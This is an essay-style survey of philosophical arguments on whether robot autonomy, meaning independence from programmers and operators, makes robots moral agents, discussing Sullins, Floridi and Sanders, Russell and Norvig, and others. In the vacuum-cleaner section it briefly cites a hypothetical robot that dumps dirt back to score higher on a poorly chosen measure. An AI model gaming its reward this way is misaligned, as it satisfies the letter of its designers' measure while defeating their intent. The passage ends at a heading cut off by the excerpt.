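# Robot autonomy as independence from programmers and operators in arguments about moral agency

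## What do engineers and philosophers mean by an autonomous robot?

Robot autonomy, in arguments about moral agency, is a robot's independence from the people who build, program and run it. In the 2000s several philosophers and computer ethicists made some form of this independence a condition for counting a robot as a moral agent, something that can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, bear responsibility for it. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without a human at the controls, while philosophers call people autonomous if they govern themselves. A machine can be fully autonomous in the engineers' sense and not at all in the philosophers', so these arguments depend heavily on which sense a writer means.

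### Why the question arose in the 2000s

Engineers had planned autonomous machines for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a 1983 proposal by DARPA, the American defence research agency, for land, sea and air vehicles that would carry out reconnaissance and attack missions on their own. Critics in 1986 dismissed it as fantasy. Such weapons later became real, at least against targets that are easy to identify, such as ships and tanks.

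By the mid-2000s, robots were also being used outside factories. Sullins (2006) examined the moral status of these machines in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* In a later revision, he described robots working in healthcare, search and rescue, and war, and robotic vacuum cleaners and toys entering homes. He contrasted these robots with what he called the standard model of technology in ethics, in which a user harms a victim with a tool and we blame the user.

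The model still fits many robots. A telerobot is a robot that a human operator steers from a distance. Sullins's examples include the Mars rovers, deep-sea exploration robots and the Predator drone. Humans make all of a telerobot's major decisions, so they also supply its moral reasoning, and the operators, programmers and designers receive the praise or blame. One worry about operators is that distance may make it easier for them to choose to kill.

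A robot is harder to treat as a simple tool when it selects some of its major actions through its own programming. The user of a robot vacuum cleaner does not choose its route, and the programmer has never seen the room. Sullins compared the case to a guide dog. A trainer prepares the dog, a blind person relies on it, and most people praise both the trainer and the dog when it does its work well. He conceded that no robot of the time, or of the near future, came close to a guide dog's cognitive abilities. His argument therefore did not depend on very clever robots, only on a machine between the programmer and the user that did not behave quite like a hammer.

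Learning software raised a different problem for the same model. Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which change their own rules can act in ways their makers can neither predict nor control, so there may be some harms for which no one is justly responsible. Floridi and Sanders published their account of artificial moral agents the same year, and Sparrow applied the worry about responsibility to autonomous weapons in 2007. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006), published in the same December 2006 journal issue as Sullins's paper, separated three subjects that people were confusing: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro also proposed a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually as they gain abilities.

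### Agents, patients, persons and the conditions of responsibility

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Himma treats a moral agent as something that others can properly hold accountable for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders require less, since they hold that a machine can be the source of a wrong without being an appropriate target for blame.

A moral patient is something that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient and not an agent. "Person" is the most demanding of the three terms, since philosophers usually tie it to consciousness, intention and free will. They also usually hold that only persons are responsible agents. Sullins disagreed and wanted robots to qualify as moral agents without being persons, so he needed another feature to separate a moral agent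 from a tool. His first of three conditions is significant autonomy from programmers and operators.

Even the term "ethical agent" has weaker and stronger senses. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, explain a scale by the philosopher James Moor. The weakest kind of agent is something like a kettle that can burn your hand, followed by a cash machine with honest dealing hard-coded into it, and then a program that represents ethical rules and applies them to new cases. The strongest is the full ethical agent, which also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Knowing only that a robot is somewhere on this scale therefore tells us very little about blame.

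Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The first is control, which requires that the person had an adequate degree of freedom in acting. On a common reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means that the person could have done otherwise. The second is knowledge, which requires that the person was aware of what they were doing, its likely consequences and whatever made it wrong.

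Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John pressed the button freely, so he meets the control condition. If he took it for a light switch, he fails the knowledge condition and seems to have an excuse. But most philosophers think he loses the excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet or ignored a warning sign. Many writers also require only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, not that they actually foresaw it.

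When a robot does harm, we can ask whether its designers and operators met the conditions of control and knowledge, and we can ask separately whether the robot did. A designer who, like John, had no way of knowing what the machine would do may have an excuse, but that is no reason to think the machine itself met the conditions.

### The engineers' sense

The simplest engineering definition of autonomy concerns only the human operator's role. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention, and a semi-autonomous agent as one with a human in the loop who may supply perceptual information and help carry out the task. This operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without moment-to-moment human control, comes in degrees and is always relative to someone's control. Some engineers add that the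 machine must respond to its surroundings. Formosa and Ryan follow this usage, so they count a vehicle as autonomous if it can drive many routes and react to what it meets, but not a robot with a single pre-programmed route.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, use a stronger definition. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. They note in a footnote that "autonomous" had come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", but they set that usage aside. One of their examples is a clock whose owner will fly from California to Australia. If the manufacturer somehow knew the date of the trip, it could add a mechanism that moves the hands at the right moment. The clock would then show the correct time without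 anyone touching it, but they remark that the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer. Similarly, they say that a program that looks up every action in a table prepared in advance has no autonomy at all, even if it does exactly what its makers want.

*Intelligent Agents* gives a practical reason for wanting autonomy, which is that built-in assumptions fail when the world changes. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. A later edition keeps this example but reverses the definition, saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, meaning what its sensors deliver. Neither edition requires full autonomy from the start, because a machine with no experience and no built-in knowledge could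 only act at random. The later edition says that with enough experience, a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of the knowledge it began with.

In both editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook, someone outside the agent decides what counts as success. Russell and Norvig call this standard the performance measure, and in 1995 they wrote that some authority imposes it. The agent may learn everything about how to score well without having any say in how success is defined.

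### The philosophers' sense

In philosophy, to be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-government into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself. Theories of this capacity usually require competences, such as rational thought and self-control, as well as authenticity, meaning that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense the person's own.

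In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines autonomy as the will's property of being a law to itself, so that an autonomous being acts on principles it could also will as laws for everyone. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes Gerald Dworkin's 1988 definition of autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and desires, and then either to identify with them or to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Kant's definition concerns the moral law, while Dworkin's applies to any part of a person's life. Both involve the ability to assess, adopt and revise the principles and goals on which one acts. This shared element is useful for discussing robots and can be called "moral autonomy". Some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, add a condition about how a person acquired their values,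 since a person may endorse values that someone else instilled.

Hakli and Mäkelä give an example of this ability in use. A soldier's son takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, questions his own aims as well as the army's, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. Nobody finds this story strange when it is about a man, but they ask whether one could even imagine it about a robot.

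They also give the engineers' meaning, which is the ability to perceive, learn from experience and act without an external operator, and judge it irrelevant to moral responsibility. This seems right about the definition itself, which doesn't mention choosing or revising goals. But if they mean that autonomy in this sense never bears on responsibility, they go too far, because whether an operator was steering the robot makes a large difference to whether the *operator* is to blame.

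### Four kinds of independence and one vacuum cleaner

The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy raises the possibility that independence has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which kind self-rule requires. This concern applies especially to robots, and in the literature on them "independent" can mean at least four things.

1. Independence from an operator's control. Nobody steers the machine while it works.
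2. Independence from a programmer's explicit instructions. Nobody wrote down the rule that the machine is now following.
3. Independence from a designer's prediction. The designer could not say beforehand what the machine would do.
4. Independence from a designer's choice of goals. Nobody else fixed what the machine is trying to achieve.

Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a toy robot simple enough to test against all four. It is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right or suck. Its only rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. The designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps.

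Once someone switches the robot on and leaves the room, it has the first kind of independence completely, but none of the others. The programmer wrote its only rule. As long as clean squares stay clean, a run can begin in only eight ways (two starting squares, each with four patterns of dirt), so the designer can write out all eight histories before the robot leaves the factory. If it starts in A with both squares dirty, it cleans A, moves right, cleans B, and then moves back and forth between the two clean squares until time runs out, scoring 1,998 if points are counted after every action.

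Now suppose dirt can return and the robot can learn. It keeps a tally of where and at what hour it finds dirt, and waits wherever the tally is highest. If square B is by the back door and the children come in at four, then after a few weeks the robot parks itself in B shortly before four every afternoon. No programmer wrote "be in B at four", so the robot has gained some of the second kind of independence, and by Russell and Norvig's definition it has become more autonomous. The gain is only partial because a programmer wrote the procedure for keeping the tally and acting on it.

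The designer, who knows nothing about the children, could not have predicted the four o'clock habit either. This unpredictability is the third kind of independence, and here it comes from missing information about the household. A designer with a record of the dirt could work out the robot's position at any hour. The third kind also does not require learning. A cheaper model that turns through a random angle whenever it hits a wall follows its programmer's instructions exactly, yet nobody can predict where it will be in ten minutes.

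A robot that learns more still lacks the fourth kind. In the later edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig point out that if a designer awarded points for the amount of dirt collected instead of for clean floors, a rational agent could clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again. A robot that learned to do this would have no operator and no explicit instruction to dump dirt, and its designer might be astonished, but it would still be doing what the designer's measure rewards. In the 1995 edition, they joke about a measure that gives the highest marks to a vacuum cleaner that also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. A robot that went windsurfing to score well on that measure would likewise be pursuing a goal its designer had set.

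## When is a robot independent enough of its programmers and operators?

Sullins proposed in 2006 that a robot is independent enough when nobody else is directly controlling it. This is the first of his three conditions for moral agency. He held that a robot is a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

The conditions of intention and responsibility require less than their names suggest. In his sense, a robot behaves intentionally if its behaviour is so complex that we have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. It is in a position of responsibility if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to someone, as a nurse has to a patient. The intentions need not be real in a strict philosophical sense, and the beliefs can be merely apparent as long as they guide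 what the robot does. A robot with no inner life could therefore meet both conditions, so whether it counts as a moral agent depends heavily on its autonomy.

### Nobody at the controls

Sullins asks whether we could see the robot as significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users. He means autonomy "in the engineering sense", which is that no other agent or user directly controls the machine. The robot must not be a telerobot, or be "temporarily behaving as one". He does not mean radical autonomy, which he doubts even human beings have.

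The independence condition applies to a robot at a particular time, not to a model of robot, because many machines switch between acting on their own and being controlled by an operator. A delivery robot might drive itself along the pavement and hand over to a remote driver at busy junctions. It would meet the condition only on the pavement, so if it knocked somebody down, we would need to know who was driving at that moment.

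The condition mentions programmers, but they hardly matter under his definition, because a programmer rarely has direct control of a machine while it is running. Almost any program that runs unattended is therefore independent of its programmers in this sense, including one that runs a washing machine through a fixed cycle.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sullins sets stricter standards. He says an autonomous robot must also make some of its major decisions itself, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it chooses its route. In his discussion of telerobots, he adds that a moral agent needs a significant ability to reason and to act on its reasons. The washing machine fails the first of these standards because it makes no major decisions, even though nobody is at its controls. The vacuum cleaner meets the first but probably not the second, since choosing a route hardly counts as acting on reasons. His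 definition of the condition itself requires only the absence of direct control.

Autonomy is harder to judge when machines work together, because one machine may be controlling another. In a warehouse, for example, a central program might directly control forty robots by telling them where to go. Sullins handles such cases by raising the level of abstraction (the set of features an observer has chosen to describe) from the single machine to the group. We then ask the same three questions about the group. If the group is autonomous, it receives the praise or blame, much as a group of people can when they act together.

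Judging autonomy at the level of the group makes sense for the warehouse, but it requires a rule for deciding what belongs to the group. A drone and its pilot also form a group, and there may be nobody outside that group steering it. The drone is then part of something autonomous if we describe it together with its pilot, but a telerobot if we describe it separately. Sullins requires only that the level of description be reasonable.

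### Does success add agency?

Sullins writes that a robot that nobody controls has a practical independent agency. If it also achieves its goals and tasks by acting independently, it has "effective autonomy", and the better it is at achieving them, the more agency we can ascribe to it. When this agency causes moral good or harm, he writes, we can say that the machine has moral agency.

Sullins denies that autonomy alone makes something a responsible moral agent, since it must also meet the conditions of intention and responsibility. Bacteria, animals, ecosystems, computer viruses and simple artificial life programs are all autonomous in his sense, so autonomy alone would be far too broad a test. A computer virus can spread while its author is asleep, and if it wipes a hospital's records, the harm is certainly a moral matter. But the virus presumably fails both of the other conditions, because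 we can explain everything it does without supposing that it means harm or owes anyone a duty. Sullins does allow that a credible case could be made for giving such things moral consideration, though this seems doubtful for computer viruses.

The idea that agency grows with success is harder to defend. If one of two identical robot vacuum cleaners is fitted with a stronger motor, it picks up more dirt. It is then more adept at its task and, by this measure, has more agency. But both robots still run the same program and choose the same routes, so the stronger motor seems to improve the robot's cleaning without increasing its agency.

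The measure also gives odd results in the cases where people most want to assign blame. A sentry robot that shoots a farmer instead of an intruder has failed at its task, and the more often it fails this way, the less agency it has by this measure. We don't judge people's agency this way. A clumsy burglar is as much an agent as a skilful one, and we can blame a surgeon for being incompetent.

On a better reading of the idea, success under changed conditions matters only because it is good evidence that the robot chooses its actions in response to what it encounters. If a robot still reaches the charging station after someone has moved the furniture and shut one of the doors, it is probably adjusting its actions to a goal rather than just repeating a sequence of movements, as the dung beetle does after losing its ball. The success must come from how the robot chooses what to do, so success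 due to a stronger motor would not count.

### Who set the goal?

In a footnote, Sullins explains agency as self-motivated, goal-driven behaviour. But his condition requires only that no one is controlling the robot while it runs, not that the robot is self-motivated. A robot can meet it while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it a minute earlier.

Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, worries that treating robots as morally responsible would help wrongdoers escape blame. One example is a person who hijacks a spouse's self-driving car to kill them and collect the life insurance. If the hijacker steers the car by remote control, Sullins can assign all the blame to the hijacker, because the car is temporarily behaving as a telerobot. But if the hijacker only changes the destination to the bottom of a quarry, nobody is directly controlling the car. It chooses its own route and speed,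 so it is autonomous, and if it reaches the quarry it is effectively autonomous as well. The car therefore meets the autonomy condition only in the second version, even though the hijacker is equally guilty in both.

Sullins could still blame the hijacker, because the car would almost certainly fail his other two conditions and he never claims that a robot's agency cancels anyone else's. But the example shows that his first condition is of little help in assigning blame, since it distinguishes steering a machine from sending it off on its own, and a person can do wrong in either case.

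Some roboticists acknowledge this limit. Ronald Arkin, who designed software intended to keep armed robots within the laws of war, says that by "autonomy" he means a weapon's ability to select and attack a target without further human intervention once someone has tasked it to do so. His definition therefore includes a person who sets the task. He does not use the word as philosophers do, to mean free will and moral agency. Similarly, *A robotocist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes all such systems as involving people to some degree and as unlikely to become moral agents any time soon. Sullins says that he uses the word in the roboticists' sense, but he makes it part of a test for moral agency.

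He defends this partly by comparing programmers with parents. He argues that programmers are only partly responsible for what their machines do, much as parents influence a person's moral decisions without being their only cause. In the 2006 printing, he concludes that the robot is therefore a possible location for moral agency. In a revised copy, which cites works up to 2009, Sullins uses the more cautious phrase "a certain amount of moral agency". In both versions, he treats the robot as one member of a community that also includes builders, marketers, users and other machines, and he does not locate moral agency in the robot alone.

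The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because parents become less responsible for their children as the children learn to judge for themselves what they were taught. A three-year-old playing alone in the next room is under nobody's direct control, but we don't call the child a moral agent, and if the child floods the bathroom we question the parents' supervision. If robots are like children in this respect, the important question is whether they can assess what their programmers gave them, and a test for direct control can't settle that. Even if the programmers are only part of the cause, the robot isn't necessarily responsible for the rest, which may be due to the user, the weather or bad luck.

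Sullins would reply that nobody chooses their goals from nothing. He argues, in response to a critic, Selmer Bringsjord, that culture and upbringing program people too. This may be a good reason not to require a robot to invent its own goals, but it doesn't justify a condition that ignores where the goals came from and whether the robot can do anything about them.

### The guide dog and its wants

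Sullins relies mainly on the guide dog to argue that something can fall between a person and a tool. He defines technology broadly, as the manipulation of nature to human ends, so a domestic dog counts as a technology because people have bred dogs for thousands of years. He gives two reasons for thinking that a good guide dog itself deserves moral praise.

The less controversial reason is that a thing that performs its function well has as much moral value as the actions it makes possible. But this applies equally to a well-made white cane, which also helps a blind person cross the road, and nobody thinks a cane is more than a tool.

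His more contentious reason is that animals have wants, desires and states of well-being of their own. He calls this a kind of autonomy, weaker than ours but strong enough to give the dog a claim to moral rights and possibly "some meagre moral responsibilities". This separates the dog from the cane, but it uses "autonomy" in a different sense from the condition he sets for robots, which is the absence of direct control. A robot vacuum cleaner working alone in an empty flat has more autonomy in that sense than a guide dog in harness, which spends much of its day taking commands, even though the vacuum cleaner has, as far as anyone can tell, no wants of its own.

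Balogh also rejects the analogy, but accepts that a guide dog bears some moral responsibility while denying that a robot can. Balogh argues that a dog has dispositions before any human intervenes, whereas people engineer a machine's whole nature. Training and breeding differ from programming because they work on existing biological material, which limits what a trainer can do. Even a machine that learns does so in a way that people designed.

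This argument has some merit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Balogh points out that dogs of one breed behave alike even when they grow up in different homes, and that breeds behave differently from one another. This suggests that much of a dog's behaviour is inherited, but not that it is independent of people, because people made the breeds. A collie, for example, has the urge to herd before any training because shepherds spent generations selecting for it.

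Balogh also considers the reply that natural selection designed the dog just as engineers designed the robot. Balogh answers that nobody can show any forethought or intention behind natural selection, so there is no designer who could be responsible instead of the dog. Again, this only rules out someone else being responsible. It doesn't show that the dog is, since lightning has no designer either and we don't hold it responsible for burning down a barn.

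The analogy requires only that things can go well or badly for the robot, as they can for a dog, not that its nature be untouched by people. A dog wants food, exercise and company, and a trainer relies on those wants when rewarding it. A robot's score can go up or down, but there is no reason to think that a robot vacuum cleaner cares about its score. So the analogy fails for the robots Sullins was considering, except in the weak sense in which it also covers the cane. Even if a robot had real wants, as a dog does, that would be a good reason to call it a moral patient but not yet an agent.

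### Guard dogs and the complaint from Arkin

Sullins claims little for the robots of his day. His example of a full moral agent is a robot that cares for elderly people. It would have to be autonomous, act intentionally and understand its role in the health system's responsibility towards the patient, and he says no such robot was available. A lesser machine might still have autonomy and intentions, and we would then need a good reason to destroy it or interfere with it. We would not have to treat it as an equal, and it should not be used as though it were a full moral agent. Yet he concludes that even the modest robots of the day can be moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. This is consistent with there being no full moral agents among them if moral agency comes in degrees, though the lower degrees then carry very little responsibility.

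Sullins proposes that we treat robots in police work and war as we treat guard dogs. He expects them to make decisions that could end in tragedy long before they are our equals. The most significant moral question is then the decision to own and operate one, and most of the praise or blame belongs to the owners and operators. In his guide dog example, by contrast, the dog shared the praise with its trainer. Sullins doesn't explain the difference, but it probably suits anyone who worries that owners will use their machines to avoid blame.

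In a 2007 technical report for the US Army Research Office, Arkin complained that this view "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". He held that the fault always lies with a human being, whether a user, commander, designer or manufacturer. It may be hard to work out which of them is to blame, and considering the robot as well makes it harder.

The complaint appears only in the revised copy. Sullins answers there that it will be some time before we meet machines we recognise as moral equals, but that we must watch how they develop and grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. He then repeats the comparison with guard dogs. The 2006 printing, published a year before Arkin's report, already contained this whole answer except for the opening words, "But I would counter that", so Sullins evidently thought he had met the objection in advance.

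To some extent he had. If owners and operators take most of the blame for the robots we actually have, calling those robots agents of a sort hardly complicates anything. And if a robot really were a moral agent, complexity would not be a good reason to deny it. Blame is harder to divide when three people commit a crime together than when one person acts alone, but we still treat all three as moral agents.

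The answer is less convincing about how to divide the blame when a patrol robot shoots a bystander. Sullins assigns most of it to the owners and operators but does not say who gets the rest. If the programmers get it, Arkin is right that the robot's agency makes no difference to how blame is assigned. If the robot gets some of it, Sullins needs to explain why a machine that is not yet a full moral agent deserves blame, beyond the fact that nobody was controlling it.

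## Can autonomy be defined by how a system changes state?

Sullins's condition concerns who controls a robot. Two years earlier, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had called a system autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, a definition that doesn't mention control. This was one of their three conditions for being an agent. They also argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they called "mind-less morality". Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restated the argument with further examples and answered some objections.

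### Choosing what to describe

The whole argument is relative to a level of abstraction, which is the term Sullins also used for an observer's choice of features. Each feature is a variable with a fixed range of possible values. A surveyor might describe a house by its floor area and the state of its roof, while a bank might describe it by its price and outstanding mortgage. Both descriptions can be accurate even though they share no features.

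Floridi denies that this makes every description as good as any other. He compares levels of abstraction to tools. Whether a tool is right depends on the job, and many tools are wrong for a given job. A child can use his father's shoes as toy ships because only their shape matters in the game, but a sailor like Columbus needs a different way of describing ships.

Floridi thinks people cannot agree on what an agent is because they try to define the word without first fixing a level of abstraction. He prefers Alan Turing's approach to intelligence. In 1950, Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent. Floridi starts with a very coarse level, at which an agent is any system that affects its surroundings. A person is no different from an earthquake at this level, so he adds the three conditions to separate them.

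The choice of level also determines what counts as a stimulus. A car seems to reach 60 miles an hour by itself if an observer records its speed but not the position of its accelerator pedal. Once the observer records the pedal too, the acceleration counts as a response to the driver's foot.

### Three conditions on a changing system

The conditions apply to a transition system, which is a set of states and a rule for moving between them. Let T be the rule, so that T(s, x) is the state that follows state s when input x arrives. If the next state is partly random, T gives the probability of each possible next state.

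An automatic shop door is a simple example. At any moment it either is closed or has been open for some number of seconds, and its only input is a signal that somebody is standing in front of it.

- Interactivity means that the system and its surroundings can act on each other. For the surroundings to affect the system, there must be some state s and two different inputs x and y for which T(s, x) differs from T(s, y). The closed door opens if somebody is there and stays closed otherwise. It affects its surroundings in turn by letting the person in.
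- Autonomy means that the system can change state without input. For some state s, T(s, no input) is different from s. When the door has been open for ten seconds and nobody is there, it closes.
- Adaptability means that interactions can change the rule itself, so that a new rule T′ replaces T. Suppose the door waits one second longer each time it closes on somebody. After the first accident, a door that has been open for ten seconds with nobody there stays open, although the same state and the same lack of input used to make it close.

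Floridi illustrates the conditions by asking what a video camera would record in thirty seconds. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is autonomous, because it keeps swinging with nobody pushing it, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive. He classes a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, and the solar system as autonomous and adaptable but not interactive. Of his examples, only Alice meets all three conditions. Some of these classifications are puzzling. For example, it isn't clear how thirty seconds of film could show the solar system changing its rules. But he is right that the length of the film matters, because over centuries even a rock interacts with its surroundings as the weather wears it away.

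### The matchbox machine

Floridi's main example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) using only matchboxes and beads. Menace plays O and moves first. It has one matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face, counting symmetrical positions as the same. Each box contains beads, with one colour for each legal move. To make a move, its operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the move for that colour. Menace makes at most five moves in a game, so it uses at most five boxes.

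If Menace lost the game, the operator removes one bead of the colour it played from each of those boxes. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour to each box, and after a win adds three.

Suppose one box holds twelve beads, and four of them are green, the colour for the centre square. Menace then plays the centre from that position with a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If it wins after playing the centre, one green bead becomes four, so the box has 7 green beads out of 15 and the probability rises to 47%. A draw would have left 5 out of 13 (38%), and a loss 3 out of 11 (27%). Floridi's wording could also mean that every green bead becomes four, which would give 16 out of 24 after a win, but this would change only the speed of learning.

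If Menace lost the first four games in which it played the centre from this position, all the green beads would be gone and it could never make that move there again. Floridi writes that after enough games Menace can no longer make a losing move. This presumably requires an opponent good enough to punish bad moves.

He then considers Menace at three levels of abstraction.

| What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
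|---|---|---|---|
| The moves and result of a single game | Yes | Yes | No |
| The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games, the beads and the operating instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who watches a single game cannot tell whether Menace's rule has changed, because they have nothing to compare the game with. Over a long tournament, they will notice that Menace starts to play the centre more often from the same position. The rule then seems to have changed, and at this level Menace is an agent.

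An observer who can also see the beads and the instructions will find that Menace follows a fixed rule in the same games. The probability of a move is always the number of beads of its colour divided by the total number of beads in the box. The win changed these numbers from 4 and 12 to 7 and 15, but they are part of the machine's state, and the instructions for changing them were there from the start. Floridi therefore concludes that Menace is not an agent at this level.

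His reason for calling Menace autonomous, that its moves seem to be non-deterministic, is weak because an unpredictable move can still be a response to something else. A die lands unpredictably, but it doesn't move until somebody throws it. Most of Menace's moves are replies to its opponent. Its opening move would be better evidence because the board is empty, although somebody still has to open the matchbox to produce that move.

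His remarks on adaptability are also in tension. He notes in his definition that adaptability may follow from the other two conditions if a system stores its rules as part of its internal state and the observer can see them there. The beads seem to be this kind of stored rule, yet he concludes that Menace is not adaptable when the observer can see them.

### Whose level counts?

Floridi applies the matchbox example to modern software. Early users could read a program's code, but most users today cannot, so they are in the same position as the person watching the tournament. He thinks a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for them. An email filter that learns which messages a person wants therefore counts as an agent for its user, but not for someone who reads its code.

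Oddly, this means a company could stop its software from being an agent, at least for people who read the code, by publishing the code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) apply the same method to the difference between users and designers in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. An obvious objection is that autonomy defined this way depends on the observer rather than the machine.

Floridi argues that reading the code doesn't prove there was never a moral agent. If it were enough to find a level at which we can trace behaviour back to a mechanism or a designer, neuroscience might one day prove that human beings aren't moral agents either. This is a good reason not to treat a mechanical explanation as disproof of agency, but it doesn't justify treating the lack of one as evidence for agency, as choosing the user's level seems to do.

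### When is an agent a moral agent?

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. In the 2013 version, Floridi ties good and evil to whether an action enriches or damages the world, which he understands as made up of information, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this. The requirement is weak enough that the shop door also meets it if it can break somebody's fingers. The door is then a moral agent at the level of a regular customer who sees it wait longer after each accident.

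To make the result seem less strange, Floridi asks us to imagine watching two figures, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both respond to a patient's condition, use past and new information to adjust the room temperature, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial. Floridi argues that if we can't tell which is which, we should accept that some moral agents are artificial.

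But two things can look the same on camera and still differ morally. A security camera might show two men walking out of a shop with unpaid goods, one a thief and the other a sleepwalker. We would treat them very differently once we knew. Floridi could answer that sleepwalking affects whether the man is responsible, not whether he was the source of the loss. His argument therefore depends on separating these two questions, which he does in reply to objections.

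First, though, he needs a way to judge whether an artificial moral agent is good or bad. He uses a threshold, which is a function of the features recorded at the chosen level. People agree on a tolerance, and the agent is morally good as long as the function's value never exceeds it. For a hospital ward thermostat that can adjust its own criteria, the function could measure the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

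An email filter could be judged by the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong place. If the tolerance is 2%, a filter that misplaces 30 messages out of 2,000 (1.5%) is morally good, and one that misplaces 50 (2.5%) is bad. Floridi considers a stricter standard on which a single mistake makes the filter bad, but finds a percentage more realistic because the filter keeps learning. Menace can also be good or bad, though the example is a little contrived. If a company uses it in a computer game and it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, it could count as bad because players may falsely believe that they are better than they are.

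Floridi doubts that anyone could state all the relevant features mathematically for a human agent, and he accepts that people set the tolerance using ethical judgement. So if the filter's owners cut the tolerance from 2% to 1%, a filter with an error rate of 1.5% goes from good to bad without doing anything differently. The threshold is therefore useful as a standard of acceptable performance, much like the performance measure in Russell and Norvig's textbook. But a machine can meet it without making any moral judgement, since people have already made that judgement.

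### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi replies to the objections that artificial agents lack goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. He dismisses the first quickly, because software can pursue goals and an observer could easily add them to the list of recorded features. On intentional states, he argues that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's mind, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard people as sources of good and harm even if they were zombies with no thoughts or feelings.

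He argues that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. They also pass what he calls the usual practical test: they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptable. He thinks this is enough for his purposes and avoids the debate about determinism.

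Being able to reach more than one next state is a very limited kind of freedom. Menace could have played in a corner if the operator had drawn a white bead instead of a green one, just as a roulette wheel could have stopped on a different number. And a system often seems non-deterministic only because the chosen level of abstraction leaves out whatever determined the next state. An observer who knew exactly where each bead lay and how the operator's fingers would move might be able to predict the draw. The control required for blame seems to involve more than the possibility of a different outcome. At the least, the person's view of the alternatives should affect which one occurs.

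This isn't a serious problem for Floridi, since he doesn't want to blame Menace. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent, and says that the objection about responsibility is the only one with real strength. He answers that moral agents need only be accountable. An agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if it is the source. It is also responsible, and deserves praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states.

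Floridi gives Oedipus as an example of a human being who is accountable but not responsible. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, but he did both, and he remains the source of the evil. Floridi makes a similar point about a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person. The dog is playing a game and bears no responsibility, but it is the source of a morally good action. Parents also correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do.

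Floridi suggests that people could act on this kind of accountability by monitoring and modifying a harmful program, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without a backup, much as antivirus software already repairs, quarantines or deletes infected files. He argues that this is often easier than finding a person to hold accountable. Large teams write software using components of uncertain origin, others maintain it for years, and programs on the same computer can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

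It helps to know which program to repair, but we can identify the source of a problem without calling it a moral agent. Floridi himself says that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than building higher river banks to prevent a flood. We can build the banks without thinking of the river as a moral agent, so it is hard to see what we gain by calling the program one.

He also uses the two terms inconsistently. He says that accountability is necessary for responsibility, but that parents may be responsible for how their adult children behave without being accountable for it. Similarly, he says that engineers will be responsible for what they design even if they may not be accountable for it. Perhaps he means that the engineers are accountable and responsible for their design work, while the machine is accountable for what it later does. This would fit his statement that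 an artificial agent's moral status does not relieve its creator of responsibility.

### Is there a better level?

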